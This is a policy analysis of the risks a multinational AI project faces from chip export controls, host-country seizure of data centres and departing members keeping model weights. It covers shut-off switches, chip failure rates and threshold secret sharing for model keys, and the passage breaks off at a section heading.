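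Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The first group was more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for its international partners, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

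In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. Lutnick kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

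The danger probably did not justify the shutdown. Every older, weaker model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. A joint project could therefore follow its own safety rules and still lose access if officials in the supplying state judged a risk differently.

### What such an order would do to a joint project

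In the example project, the same order from A would lock out researchers from B, C, D and E, even those working in A's laboratories. Those four members pay 60 percent of the budget. A would keep its chips and its half of the compute, and its citizens would keep their access if the project could tell them apart from everyone else.

The designers therefore have to choose whether to verify the nationality of every account holder. If they do, the project can obey an order against foreigners without stopping all work, but A also loses less by issuing the order, because its own researchers can carry on. In June 2026 the United States could not exclude foreigners without also shutting out American companies and government agencies, which probably added to the pressure for a quick settlement. Once there was an approved list, American organisations were the first to regain access.

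The exemption of 26 June offers a better model. It applied to whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort staff by nationality. A project could ask A for the same treatment before signing chip contracts. The licence would name the project, every member's research bodies and the staff they assign to the work.

How easily A can cut off B's access also depends on where the model runs. The directive took effect within hours because Anthropic operated the models and could close every account itself. If B ran a copy on its own machines, A could no longer end everyone's access from one place. To stop that copy, A would need B's cooperation or would have to threaten the companies that supply B. A treaty might still require B to cooperate.

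An unrelated quarrel could also harm a project. Bove reports that the US defence department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government also intervened with a company it did not dislike. Spencer Fane notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request.

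### Lists of trusted countries

Members could try to avoid these problems by getting onto a list of friendly states. The most ambitious list so far was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes its three tiers. Eighteen close allies had preferential access to chips, countries under US arms embargoes had almost none, and everyone else faced caps on imported computing power. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time, using a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations.

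The rule would have divided the founders of the European Future AI Initiative. Finland, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were among the eighteen favoured countries, but Luxembourg and Poland were not. A project with members in different tiers would have had to put its chips in the favoured countries, making those members harder to replace.

The arrangement did not last, even for the eighteen. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights. The removal gives a joint project little protection, because the June directive had already restricted two models without relying on that control.

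The regulation that removed the Diffusion Rule also added new chip controls. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said they were meant to stop Chinese and other restricted users from renting chips in third countries. The department filed the text on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, before public comments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the compute of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model.

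Data centres that share work over a network count as one for this threshold, so if C rented spare capacity to a Chinese company, the project could also need licences for chips going to B. The control also covers later changes in use, so the project would need to approve its hosts' outside customers even after the chips arrived.

The same regulation requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. An international project in Singapore would therefore need a licence for chips that an American company there might be able to buy without one. Belonging to Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, evidently does not exempt a country from new controls, since Singapore had taken part from the start.

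At their summit in Evian in June 2026, G7 leaders considered letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban on foreigners, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). This scheme was closer to what a joint project would need. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that by the end of the summit the leaders had promised closer coordination but were still discussing the scheme. Two weeks later the United States withdrew the ban, which restored access but gave allies no lasting right to it.

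### How quickly a cut-off would hurt

If A stops all deliveries, repairs and updates but leaves the chips in B and C running, those chips will fail one by one, and nobody will replace them.

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models contains one of the most detailed public records of chip failures. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times, and faults in the chips' memory interrupted it another 72 times. If each of these 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost 1.3 percent of its chips in 54 days, or about 9 percent in a year at that rate.

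These are now historical data from one company and one generation of chips. The estimate probably overstates permanent losses, because technicians can fix some faults with a restart or repair. However, Meta had fairly new chips and access to the manufacturer, and an isolated project would have neither after a few years.

If 9 percent of the chips were lost each year, 91 percent would remain after one year, 83 percent after two and 75 percent after three. Falling behind the leading developers would be a much larger problem than losing chips. Drawing on a 2024 study, Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. Cost is only a rough stand-in for training compute, and the older trend may not continue, so the table also includes slower growth. Its figures are for a project that starts level with the leading developers and then receives no new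 chips.

| Yearly growth at the frontier | Project's size relative to the frontier after three years, if no chips fail | The same, if 9% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% |
| 1.5 times | 30% | 22% |
| 2 times | 13% | 9% |
| 3.5 times | 2% | 2% |

If the frontier doubles every year, the project's size relative to the frontier halves in one year, even if no hardware fails. Failures alone would take more than seven years to halve the cluster. The two effects would matter equally only if the frontier grew by about 10 percent a year.

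In the example project, the damage would start earlier, because A also hosts half of the compute. If A withdrew its data centres at the same time, B and C would have 50 percent of the original chips on the first day and 38 percent after three years. If frontier compute doubled every year, that 38 percent would be less than 5 percent of the frontier by then.

A model's quality depends only partly on chips. Better training methods let developers get more from the same hardware, and the remaining members could keep improving their methods. But the leading developers could do the same, and they would have more chips to test ideas on.

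How much this matters depends on the project's purpose. If the members mainly want to run an existing model for hospitals, research or public services, three quarters of the chips may be enough. If they want to train the best model in the world, they have perhaps a year to find another supplier. The members could keep the cluster running on its last drivers and firmware for some time, but they would have to isolate it more carefully from outside networks because nobody would fix newly discovered security flaws.

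### Stocks, second suppliers and licences

Storing spare chips is an obvious precaution, but an expensive one with a small benefit. Suppose the chips in B and C cost €6 billion. Replacing 9 percent of them each year for three years would take spares worth about €1.6 billion, which is more than C contributes in a year. If B and C's cluster started level with the frontier and the frontier doubled every year, the cluster would be at 13 percent of the frontier's scale after three years with the spares and 9 percent without them.

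The project would do better to install the extra chips at once. It would then start with 27 percent more compute than planned and, after three years of failures, still have 96 percent of the planned amount. Stored chips do no training and still become outdated. Stockpiling makes more sense for switches, power supplies and cooling pumps, which cost far less and can each put many working chips out of use when they fail.

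A second chip family would protect the project from a shortage or a dispute with one company, but not necessarily from a government's export controls. Nvidia and its competitor AMD both need American licences. A European design made in Taiwan might also need one under the foreign direct product rule. Huawei's Ascend chips come from a separate supply chain, but they would make the project depend on China. The US Commerce Department also warned in May 2025 that using them could breach American export rules.

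A government can create an alternative supplier if it is willing to accept worse chips for a while. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, China discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington had approved limited sales, even though the H200 was better than the domestic chips available to them. Beijing wanted the demand to go to Chinese manufacturers. Members of a joint project would find this harder, because they would have to agree on whose industry to support and on training weaker models in the meantime.

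Changing chips also means rewriting software, because most AI developers use Nvidia's CUDA, a set of programming tools that works only with Nvidia chips. The move need not be expensive for a project of this size. If 200 engineers at €250,000 each spent a year on it, the bill would be €50 million, or half a percent of the example project's annual budget. AI can now do much of the rewriting, but the engineers would still have to find the faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together. A year's delay after a cut-off would cost far more than the engineers, so the project should run a smaller cluster on a second family of chips from the start and regularly train a test model on it.

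Long-term licences could make a cut-off slower and harder to justify. They would need the protections that Anthropic lacked: written criteria for withdrawal, several months' notice and a hearing. They should also cover repairs, software updates and technical advice, since permission to buy a chip is of limited use if the manufacturer is not allowed to help when it fails. But a government that can grant a licence can usually revoke it, and the Diffusion Rule lasted only four months after the change of president. A licence written into national law would be harder to cancel than one that depends on a minister's letter.

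Escrow would be another way to secure repairs and software. The supplier would deposit spare parts, diagnostic tools and firmware source code with a neutral party, which would release them if support stopped. The deposit would have to be held outside A, with A's export approval already in place, because A could otherwise block the release. Source code alone would not be enough for chips that accept only firmware digitally signed by the manufacturer. Manufacturers would be very reluctant to hand over the signing keys, so the project might have to settle for tested copies of the latest firmware and a large stock of spare parts.

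Finally, members that supply other parts of the chip supply chain could threaten to retaliate. D could stop selling machines to A or, for a faster effect, stop servicing the ones A has. A member that made memory could hurt A within months by withholding it. Retaliation would not restore the project's access in time for the next training run, so the threat is more useful for preventing a cut-off than for recovering from one. It also works only if the member is prepared to lose sales, and A may be able to apply its export law to machines that contain A's technology.

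China has shown that such retaliation can bring concessions. In October 2025 it announced wide controls on exports of rare earths. After the American and Chinese presidents met at the end of that month, each side suspended a measure for a year. China suspended its controls, and in return the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China had a near-monopoly and was willing to use it. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence, so they would probably hesitate longer before making a similar threat.

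### Whether the supplier would really do it

The main reason to tolerate dependence is that a cut-off also harms the supplier. The National (2026) reports that at the G7 summit, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called shared access a matter of "mutual interest", because American and European companies use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected. In a joint project, A would also lose the other members' money, data and researchers. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, so an order against foreigners can stop much of the supplier's own research.

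Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June directive also drove customers to competitors. The day after the directive, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that users could run it anywhere. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its model as free from the risk of export controls. The think tank CEPA expects the United States to struggle to persuade customers that it is a reliable supplier.

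This evidence is weaker than it looks. Z.ai cannot have trained a model overnight in response to the directive, although it could have changed its advertising that quickly. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on the platform OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent among its top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the directive, and low prices are at least as likely to explain the rise.

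The United States issued the directive despite these costs. The officials who decide on a cut-off are responsible for national security, while companies, researchers and foreign partners bear much of the loss. The reversal after 18 days is less reassuring for a project that needs years of chip deliveries than for someone who can wait that long, especially as the United States kept the power to act again.

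Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Although Europe was an ally, it built Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that allies duplicate a vital service when one state controls it, because they can never fully trust assurances of access.

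A satellite system, however, remains useful for many years after launch, while a training cluster needs new chips almost every year to keep up. Members would therefore have to keep paying for independence, rather than buying it once as Europe did with Galileo. A more realistic plan for most projects would be to secure enough chips outside A to run the current model for several years, and to accept that training the next one depends on A's consent.

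## Where the data centres stand and who can switch them off

Even after a project has bought and installed its chips, it depends on the host country to run them. The host's grid powers the data centre, and its police can decide who enters. A host member that leaves the project therefore keeps the practical ability to run the machines, whoever legally owns them and whatever the treaty provides.

Control of a site can matter more than whose territory it is on. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia kept 36 satellites that the company OneWeb had sent to the Baikonur launch site instead of launching them, as Behind the Black's *Russian scientists defy Rogozin, will not reactivate German instrument on Spektr-RG telescope* mentions. Baikonur is in Kazakhstan, but Russia leases and runs it.

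### What the law protects

The closest existing model for shared data centres is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the European Union (EU) and participating states buy supercomputers together. Under the EU's 2021 rules, EuroHPC owns the most powerful machines, but a national computing centre houses and operates each one. The EU pays up to half of the costs and receives a proportional share of the computing time. The host country or a group of countries pays the rest. After at least five years of operation, EuroHPC can sell the machine, scrap it or transfer it to the host, which then pays EuroHPC the machine's remaining value.

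EuroHPC signs a hosting agreement with a national centre before it buys a supercomputer. The agreement covers access, service and liability, and the Court of Justice of the European Union settles disputes. This gives EuroHPC a good claim to the machine or its value, but the national centre's staff run the machine every day.

A member can leave EuroHPC six months after giving notice, but it remains bound by obligations it took on before then. The exit clause has no terms for supercomputers in the departing member's country. EuroHPC's supercomputers must be located in a participating EU country, so if a host country left, any EuroHPC supercomputer there would break this rule. Former members that helped pay for EuroHPC's earlier machines keep their votes on decisions about those machines.

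EuroHPC also has the European Union's legal immunities. The protocol that grants them makes the Union's premises inviolable and exempts them from search, requisition and confiscation. This protection probably does not cover the hall that houses a EuroHPC supercomputer, because the hall belongs to the national centre. The machine is protected separately, because no authority may seize Union property without permission from the Court of Justice.

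The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, uses broader wording in its agreement on immunities. The text in the Irish Statute Book protects the Council's property "wheresoever located and by whomsoever held" from confiscation and any other interference. A joint AI project should copy this wording, because many of its machines would be in other people's buildings, and should make the immunity outlast membership. When the United Kingdom left the European Union, the withdrawal terms kept Union property in the country immune until it was no longer in official use or the Union had removed it.

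Even with the best immunity clause, a host could stop the work without confiscating any chips. It could let the electricity fail, refuse visas to the project's engineers or close the site for a long safety inspection. If the host openly broke the treaty, the project could go to court, but it might not win compensation until the chips were outdated. EuroHPC is better protected than most projects would be, because a host that quit would normally still belong to the European Union and be subject to its court. A project between the United States, Europe and Japan would lack this protection because its members do not belong to a common union.

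Europe's newer rules give EuroHPC, the joint body, a smaller share of the hardware. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) provides for AI gigafactories, data centres large enough to develop very large models. A consortium that may include private companies builds and runs each one. The Union pays up to 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and EuroHPC owns the corresponding share for at least five years. The Union can instead buy computing time without owning any of the hardware.

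A public body must approve any relocation of critical assets outside the Union. This is a useful check on companies, but a host government can seize a data centre without moving it. Where a gigafactory has sites in several countries, each host organisation is separately liable for the Union money it received. If one host left, the Union could therefore pursue it for that money without making the others pay.

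### The German telescope on a Russian spacecraft

In February 2022 the German owners of eROSITA, an X-ray space telescope, switched it off while Russia controlled the spacecraft carrying it. The Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics (MPE), near Munich, built eROSITA to fly on the Russian spacecraft Spektr-RG alongside a Russian telescope, and the two launched together in July 2019. According to the University of Hamburg, eROSITA was to scan the whole sky eight times in four years.

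Neither Germany nor Russia could operate the eROSITA telescope alone. *The eROSITA X-ray telescope on SRG* (2020) reports that Germany's Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics (MPE) had full control over the instrument, but its operators needed colleagues at the Space Research Institute in Moscow to help carry out commands over a voice link. The spacecraft's control centre and main ground stations were also Russian. European stations sometimes helped receive scientific data, according to *The SRG X-ray orbital observatory, its telescopes and first scientific results* (2021).

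On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion of Ukraine, MPE put the eROSITA telescope into safe mode during a routine contact with the spacecraft. MPE's *Statement on the status of the eROSITA instrument aboard Spektr-RG (SRG)* (2022) notes that the telescope had completed four of its eight scans. Germany had told Russia of its plan, according to Interfax's *Roscosmos itself may switch on eROSITA telescope, turned off at Germany's request* (2022). The command almost certainly travelled through Russian antennas, so Germany's shut-off depended on Russian operators letting it through.

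In June Rogozin, still head of Roscosmos, said he had ordered work to begin on restarting the telescope, TASS reported. Russian scientists objected. Rashid Sunyaev, the observatory's scientific director, warned that the telescope could break down if Russia restarted it without German consent, according to DW. Lev Zelenyi of the Space Research Institute said, "No one will turn it on", and mentioned problems with commands and codes, according to Universe Magazine's *Russia loses access to the German telescope*. In October 2023, The Moscow Times reported that eROSITA had still not resumed observations.

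Germany could stop the telescope, and Russia could not easily restart it, but Germany needed Russia to resume the survey. As a result, half of the planned survey was not completed. For an AI project, this suggests that a machine's owner can use a remote shut-off to keep the host from using it, but will not get the machine back by doing so.

A data centre would be much easier to restart than eROSITA. Nobody could reach the telescope to repair it or replace its electronics, and only a few people knew how it worked. A host could send engineers into a data centre to wipe the machines and install its own software on widely used chips. Russia's scientists also had professional reasons to protect the telescope, whereas a host's security service might not be as reluctant to restart a data centre.

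### What a shut-off switch could act on

MacAskill's plan for Forethought puts half of the project's compute in the United States, partly for political reasons and partly because electricity there is relatively cheap and easy to expand. Under the draft treaty, the other half could all be in one other founding country. The plan gives the founders shut-off switches to guard against a US takeover, but its main text does not specify how they would work, and the draft treaty leaves them out.

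There are at least four things such a switch could act on.

| Target | How the switch stops the work | How a host could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | It cuts the electricity supply | Reconnect the supply or run generators |
| Network | It closes the site's outside links | Keep working inside the site, or connect new links |
| Keys | It withholds the key that unlocks the project's software and model | Wipe the machines and run other software |
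| Chips | Chips stop unless they regularly receive a signed permission | Make the chip designer sign new firmware, or alter the chips |

A host could overcome a power or network switch within hours or days, because the equipment is on its soil. A key would protect the project's model for longer, provided the host did not already have an unlocked copy, but the host could still use the chips for something else. Only a switch built into the chips would deny it the computing power. Even that might fail against A, because the chip designers are A's companies and A could order them to remove the switch.

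The switch should also work by withholding permission instead of sending a command to stop. A host can block a command by unplugging a cable, but if the machines need a new permission every 24 hours, unplugging the cable stops them within a day. A broken cable or a failed server would also stop them, so the project would need several independent ways to deliver the permission. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) refers to proposals for states to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and halt its use by withholding them, though its own analysis assumes that states will not have this power.

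### How many members should it take?

If each leader can use the switch alone, any member can halt the project. In the example project, E pays only 8 percent of the budget and would be fairly easy to replace. With its own switch, it could stop work that costs €27 million a day and demand concessions for restarting it. The switch would make every member indispensable, including those the project had made replaceable.

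The following comparison uses two invented figures. It assumes that each of the five members has a 2 percent chance a year of trying to stop the project without good reason, whether through a mistake, a stolen password or a political quarrel. It also assumes that if A seized its sites, each of the other four would have a 90 percent chance of being willing and able to act in time.

| Who must agree | Chance of an unwarranted shutdown in a year | Chance of triggering the switch after A's seizure |
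|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 9.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Any two members | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Any three members (a majority) | Under 0.01% | 95% |
| Everyone except the host | Close to zero | 66% |
| All five members | Close to zero | None, because A would refuse |

With nine founders, as in MacAskill's plan, the yearly chance of an unwarranted shutdown would rise to 17 percent if each could act alone. Requiring unanimity could block a warranted shutdown, because the host would have to vote to switch off its own site. Requiring two members works surprisingly well in this comparison, but the members may not act independently. The same dispute could lead two close allies to use the switch, and if A threatened all the others at once, even three members might not dare to act.

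A reasonable compromise would let any two members shut down one site for 72 hours. The site would then restart unless a majority of the members other than its host voted to keep it off. The 72 hours would give the other members time to check whether a seizure had happened, and the remaining sites could keep running. Each member should have one vote on this question. If votes followed equity, as in MacAskill's plan, the United States could use its majority to block a shutdown of its own sites.

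A switch is most useful as a deterrent. A member has less to gain from seizing the chips if it knows they will stop working soon afterwards. But if it seizes them anyway, switching them off does not give the remaining members any more compute.

### Losing A's sites

Suppose the example project is 40 days into a 100-day training run across all its sites when A seizes half of the compute. The first thing to save is the latest checkpoint, a stored copy of the model and everything else the software needs to resume training. For a model with roughly a trillion weights, the checkpoint would be about 16 terabytes. Copying it would take about 21 minutes over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, or about two minutes at one terabit a second, the speed that EuroHPC's rules call "hyper-connected".

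The project must make the copy before the seizure, because A can cut the link at any moment. If A's sites start sending a checkpoint to B and C every hour, the project loses at most about 80 minutes of training. B and C also need the code and the training data, which they can store in advance. The copies cannot stop A from keeping the same checkpoint.

The work left at the time of the seizure would have taken 60 days with all the compute. Without a departing host, it takes longer:

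| Host that leaves | Compute left | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60 days |
| C | 80% | 75 days |
| B | 70% | 86 days |
| A | 50% | 120 days |

These times assume that the remaining sites can work together without losing speed. If the software could use only one site at a time after A left, B's 30 percent would need 200 days.

New data centres would open too late to help this run. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited by Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt site, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, would take 12 months. Even a site built in four months would open just as B and C finished the run at half speed.

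Losing A's sites would disrupt the later runs more. In 12 months without them, the project would lose as much computing as all its sites together provide in six. Replacing them would take even longer if A also blocked sales of new chips. EuroHPC's six-month notice period would be long enough for the fastest construction so far, but the fastest plan for a gigawatt data centre would take twice as long, so a large host should give at least a year's notice.

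The project could shorten the wait by preparing empty halls in B and C, with power and cooling already connected. Chips usually cost more than the building around them, so this would be a fairly cheap precaution. If A later returned the project's chips or allowed sales of new ones, the project could install them within weeks or months.

### One site, several sites or neutral ground

| Location | Cost | Training speed | If the host seizes its site |
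|---|---|---|---|
| One site in a member state | Lowest | Fastest | The project loses all its compute |
| Sites in several member states | Higher, because each site needs its own staff, security and spare parts | Slower if a run has to span the sites | The project loses that host's share |
| One site in a neutral state | Probably higher than at the cheapest member site | As fast as any other single site | The project loses all its compute |

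Distance slows training because the sites have to exchange their changes to the model. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is two terabytes and takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, the run takes 17 times as long. If they exchange changes only every 500 steps, the run takes about 3 percent longer. But less frequent exchanges can make the model worse, as Project Tapestry's small tests suggested.

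The European rules for a gigafactory spread across several countries therefore combine two approaches. The sites must have very fast links and work as one technical system, but at least one must be large enough to count as a gigafactory by itself. The main site can then keep working on large models if it loses the others. The smaller sites could not replace it as easily, so its host would still have considerable power over the project.

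EuroHPC spreads its machines more widely. A country that hosts one of its larger supercomputers must normally wait at least five years before competing for another. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 AI factories, which give companies and researchers computing time and advice, and 13 smaller partner centres. This network would survive the loss of almost any host. However, it mainly serves many separate users, so it offers little evidence of how well scattered sites could train one frontier model.

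Spreading the sites across several hosts makes a total loss of compute less likely but leaves the average loss unchanged. If each host has the same 3 percent yearly chance of leaving as in the earlier calculation, a project with one host has a 26 percent chance of losing all its compute within ten years. With three independent hosts, each holding a third of the compute, the chance of losing at least one rises to 60 percent, but the chance of losing all three falls to 2 percent. On average, the project loses 26 percent of its compute either way. Three hosts are therefore better for a project that can work slowly but cannot survive a complete stop.

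If a neutral state hosts the data centres, no member gains the advantages of being the host, and the neutral state may have less interest in seizing the model. But it also has less to lose if the project fails, and a powerful member could press it to close the site. It would need the same chips and export licences as any other host.

The example project's main weakness is that A both supplies the chips and hosts half of the compute. If the project moved most of A's share to B, C and perhaps E, a break with A would still cut off new chips, but the project would keep most of its existing machines. B should not receive everything that moves, because it would then host 80 percent of the compute. A might refuse to join on these terms, which is why MacAskill offers the United States half of the compute. If A insisted on hosting half, the others should at least make sure the sites outside A can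 finish a training run together, and rehearse doing so while A is still a member.

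## Who holds the model weights

Hourly copies of the weights would let B and C finish a training run without A, but each government with a copy could keep it after leaving the project. A two-terabyte model fits on a single ordinary drive, and the remaining members cannot take back a readable copy.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What a leaver takes | What it loses | What the others can still do |
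|---|---|---|---|
| Every member has a copy | A complete working model | Later versions | Run and improve their own copies |
| One custodian holds the weights and members use them remotely | Past outputs, or the whole model if the custodian leaves | All access, at once | Carry on as before, or nothing if the custodian leaves |
| Licensed bodies in each state receive the weights | The licensed copy, if its government seizes it | Its licence and later versions | Run their own copies |
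| Members encrypt the weights and split the key | One share of the key and perhaps an encrypted file | Its say in unlocking the model | Unlock the model, if enough of them remain |

Giving every member a copy of the weights suits members that fear being cut off more than they fear leaks. If E left the example project with its copy, A, B, C and D could carry on as before. But E could strip out the model's safety training or pass the weights to a government outside the project. Holding five copies also gives thieves five places to break into instead of one.

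If a single member holds the weights, the effect of a withdrawal depends on who leaves. If A held the weights and E left, A could close E's accounts within minutes. If A left, the other four would lose the model, much as foreign users lost Fable 5 in June 2026.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares remote access with sending the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each participating state. Remote access is more secure, but local copies can respond faster, and the licensed bodies could adapt the model for users in their own countries. Belfield likens sending out the weights to a central plant enriching uranium and shipping the fuel to power stations under international inspection. Inspectors would look for copying of the weights and for dangerous fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

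The comparison works less well once a member leaves. A departing member that has the model weights can keep using them without resupply, while a power station has to keep ordering fuel. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but they can't detect a copied file this way because the original is intact. The departing member can also expel the inspectors.

### How to split a key

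In the fourth arrangement, the project encrypts the weights with a key of perhaps 32 bytes and uses threshold secret sharing to divide the key among the members. Any t of the n holders can rebuild the key together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, begins with eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's alternative relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. The secret, s, is the constant term of a random polynomial:

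q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here p is a prime number larger than both s and n, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. These remainders form a finite field, a limited set of numbers in which ordinary arithmetic works. The project picks the coefficients a₁ to aₜ₋₁ at random from this set. The first holder receives q(1), the second q(2), and so on.

Suppose the secret is 11, p is 17, and any three of the five members should be able to unlock the model. The project happens to pick 4 and 3 as the other coefficients, so q(x) = 11 + 4x + 3x² (mod 17). For A, q(1) is 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. The shares are:

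| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 16 | 7 | 4 |

If A, B and C pool their shares, they can find the only parabola through their three points. Its constant term is 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3), or 3 − 42 + 16 = −23. Adding 17 twice brings this into the range from 0 to 16 and gives the secret, 11.

Without C, A and B know only that the secret is C's share minus 39, mod 17. C's share could be any of 17 equally likely values, and each gives a different secret, so A and B know no more about the secret than an outsider. A real key works the same way with a much larger prime.

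### How many members should be able to unlock it

MacAskill's AGI plan, published by Forethought, would require two-thirds of the nine founding countries to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, "if technically feasible". If each country held one share, any six could unlock the model, even if the United States objected. If as few as four left with their shares, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, neither they nor the remaining five could unlock it.

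The plan would fail if the project divided key shares by equity, as it does votes. With 52 of the founders' 67 percent of equity, the United States would hold 78 percent of the key shares and could unlock the model alone. Shamir's method allows a project to give important holders extra shares, but a project that wants to restrain its largest member should give each member only one.

For the example project, the choice of threshold looks like this:

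| Members needed to unlock | Departures that lock out the rest | Could those leavers unlock an encrypted copy together? | Chance of a lockout within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 12% |
| 4 | 2 | No | 39% |
| 5 | 1 | No | 78% |

The last column uses the earlier assumption that each member independently has a 3 percent chance of leaving in any year. It also assumes that leavers take their shares with them and that the project never issues new ones. Under the same assumptions, MacAskill's six-of-nine rule has a 19 percent chance of a lockout.

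A missing share can cause trouble even without malice. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how an association of cryptographers had to cancel the result of its 2025 online election because decrypting the votes required all three trustees, and one of them, Moti Yung, had lost his key. The association then changed its rule to require only two of the three.

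Requiring three of five shares seems the best choice for the example project. The project can lose any two shares and still open the model, and an outsider who steals two learns nothing from them. The weakness is that three members leaving together could take the model and lock out the other two, but the project would hardly exist by then.

### Reissuing the key after a departure

The remaining members can make a departing member's share useless by switching to a new polynomial with the same constant term. Suppose E leaves and the project switches to q(x) = 11 + 10x + 2x² (mod 17). A now holds 6, B holds 5, C holds 8 and D holds 15. Any three of them can still recover 11. But if E stole the new shares of A and B and combined them with its own old share, the calculation would give 13 instead of 11.

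An office that knew the key could issue the new shares, but it could also leak the key. In *Proactive secret sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues describe a way to renew shares without changing the secret. In the basic form, each remaining holder creates a random polynomial whose constant term is zero and sends every other holder one value from it. The holders add these values to their old shares. The secret stays the same because the added polynomials all have a constant term of zero, and nobody has to rebuild the key.

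The project should replace the shares after every departure. Otherwise, three members that left in different years could eventually pool their old shares. The project may also need to lower the threshold, the number of shares required. If two of MacAskill's nine founders left, a two-thirds majority of the remaining seven would be five, but the existing shares would still require six. The founders would have to issue shares with the lower threshold while at least six were still present and willing to cooperate.

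Reissuing works only if the remaining holders destroy their old shares. If A and B kept theirs, 1 and 14, a thief or a disloyal official could give them to E, which could combine them with its own share and recover 11. Shamir warns that a departing holder's piece is gone only when the holder makes it inaccessible "even to himself". A departing government has little reason to do that, so the project has to rely on the remaining members to destroy their old shares.

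The project can also decrypt the weights and encrypt them again under a new key. This protects the new file, but the old key still opens any copy of the old file that E took. If E already has a decrypted copy, neither new shares nor a new key will stop E from using it.

### The chips have to read the weights

E may well have such a copy if it hosts a data centre, because chips have to read the weights to run the model. The weights also change at every step of training. If A seized its sites during a training run, it would find the current version in the chips' memory, even if the members had split the key to the stored copies. The encryption in MacAskill's plan is meant to prevent this.

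Researchers have looked for ways to run a model without letting the host see it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes two cryptographic methods, both open research problems at the time. Members could split every weight into shares and compute on them jointly, or encrypt the model so that its results become readable only when every member applies its key. Later work on encrypted computing often protects only the user's data. In the system that *Cerium* (2025) describes, the server processes the user's question while it is encrypted but holds the weights in readable form.

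Another approach is to divide the model itself. In *SLIP* (2024), a trusted party keeps part of some layers and an untrusted party runs the rest. Exchanging unmasked results would be unsafe because a layer consists largely of linear equations. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, the untrusted party could work out the missing weights from about 10,000 suitable observations, which it could collect in a few long conversations. *SLIP* therefore masks the exchanges with random numbers prepared in advance.

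If the untrusted party left the project, it would have an incomplete model. But the two parts of the model have to communicate at each divided layer. If there were 100 divided layers and a message took 20 milliseconds to travel to another country and back, generating each word or piece of a word would take two seconds. An answer of 500 pieces would take almost 17 minutes. Dividing a model this way might work within one site, but it is too slow for ordinary use between distant members.

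### How far confidential computing has come

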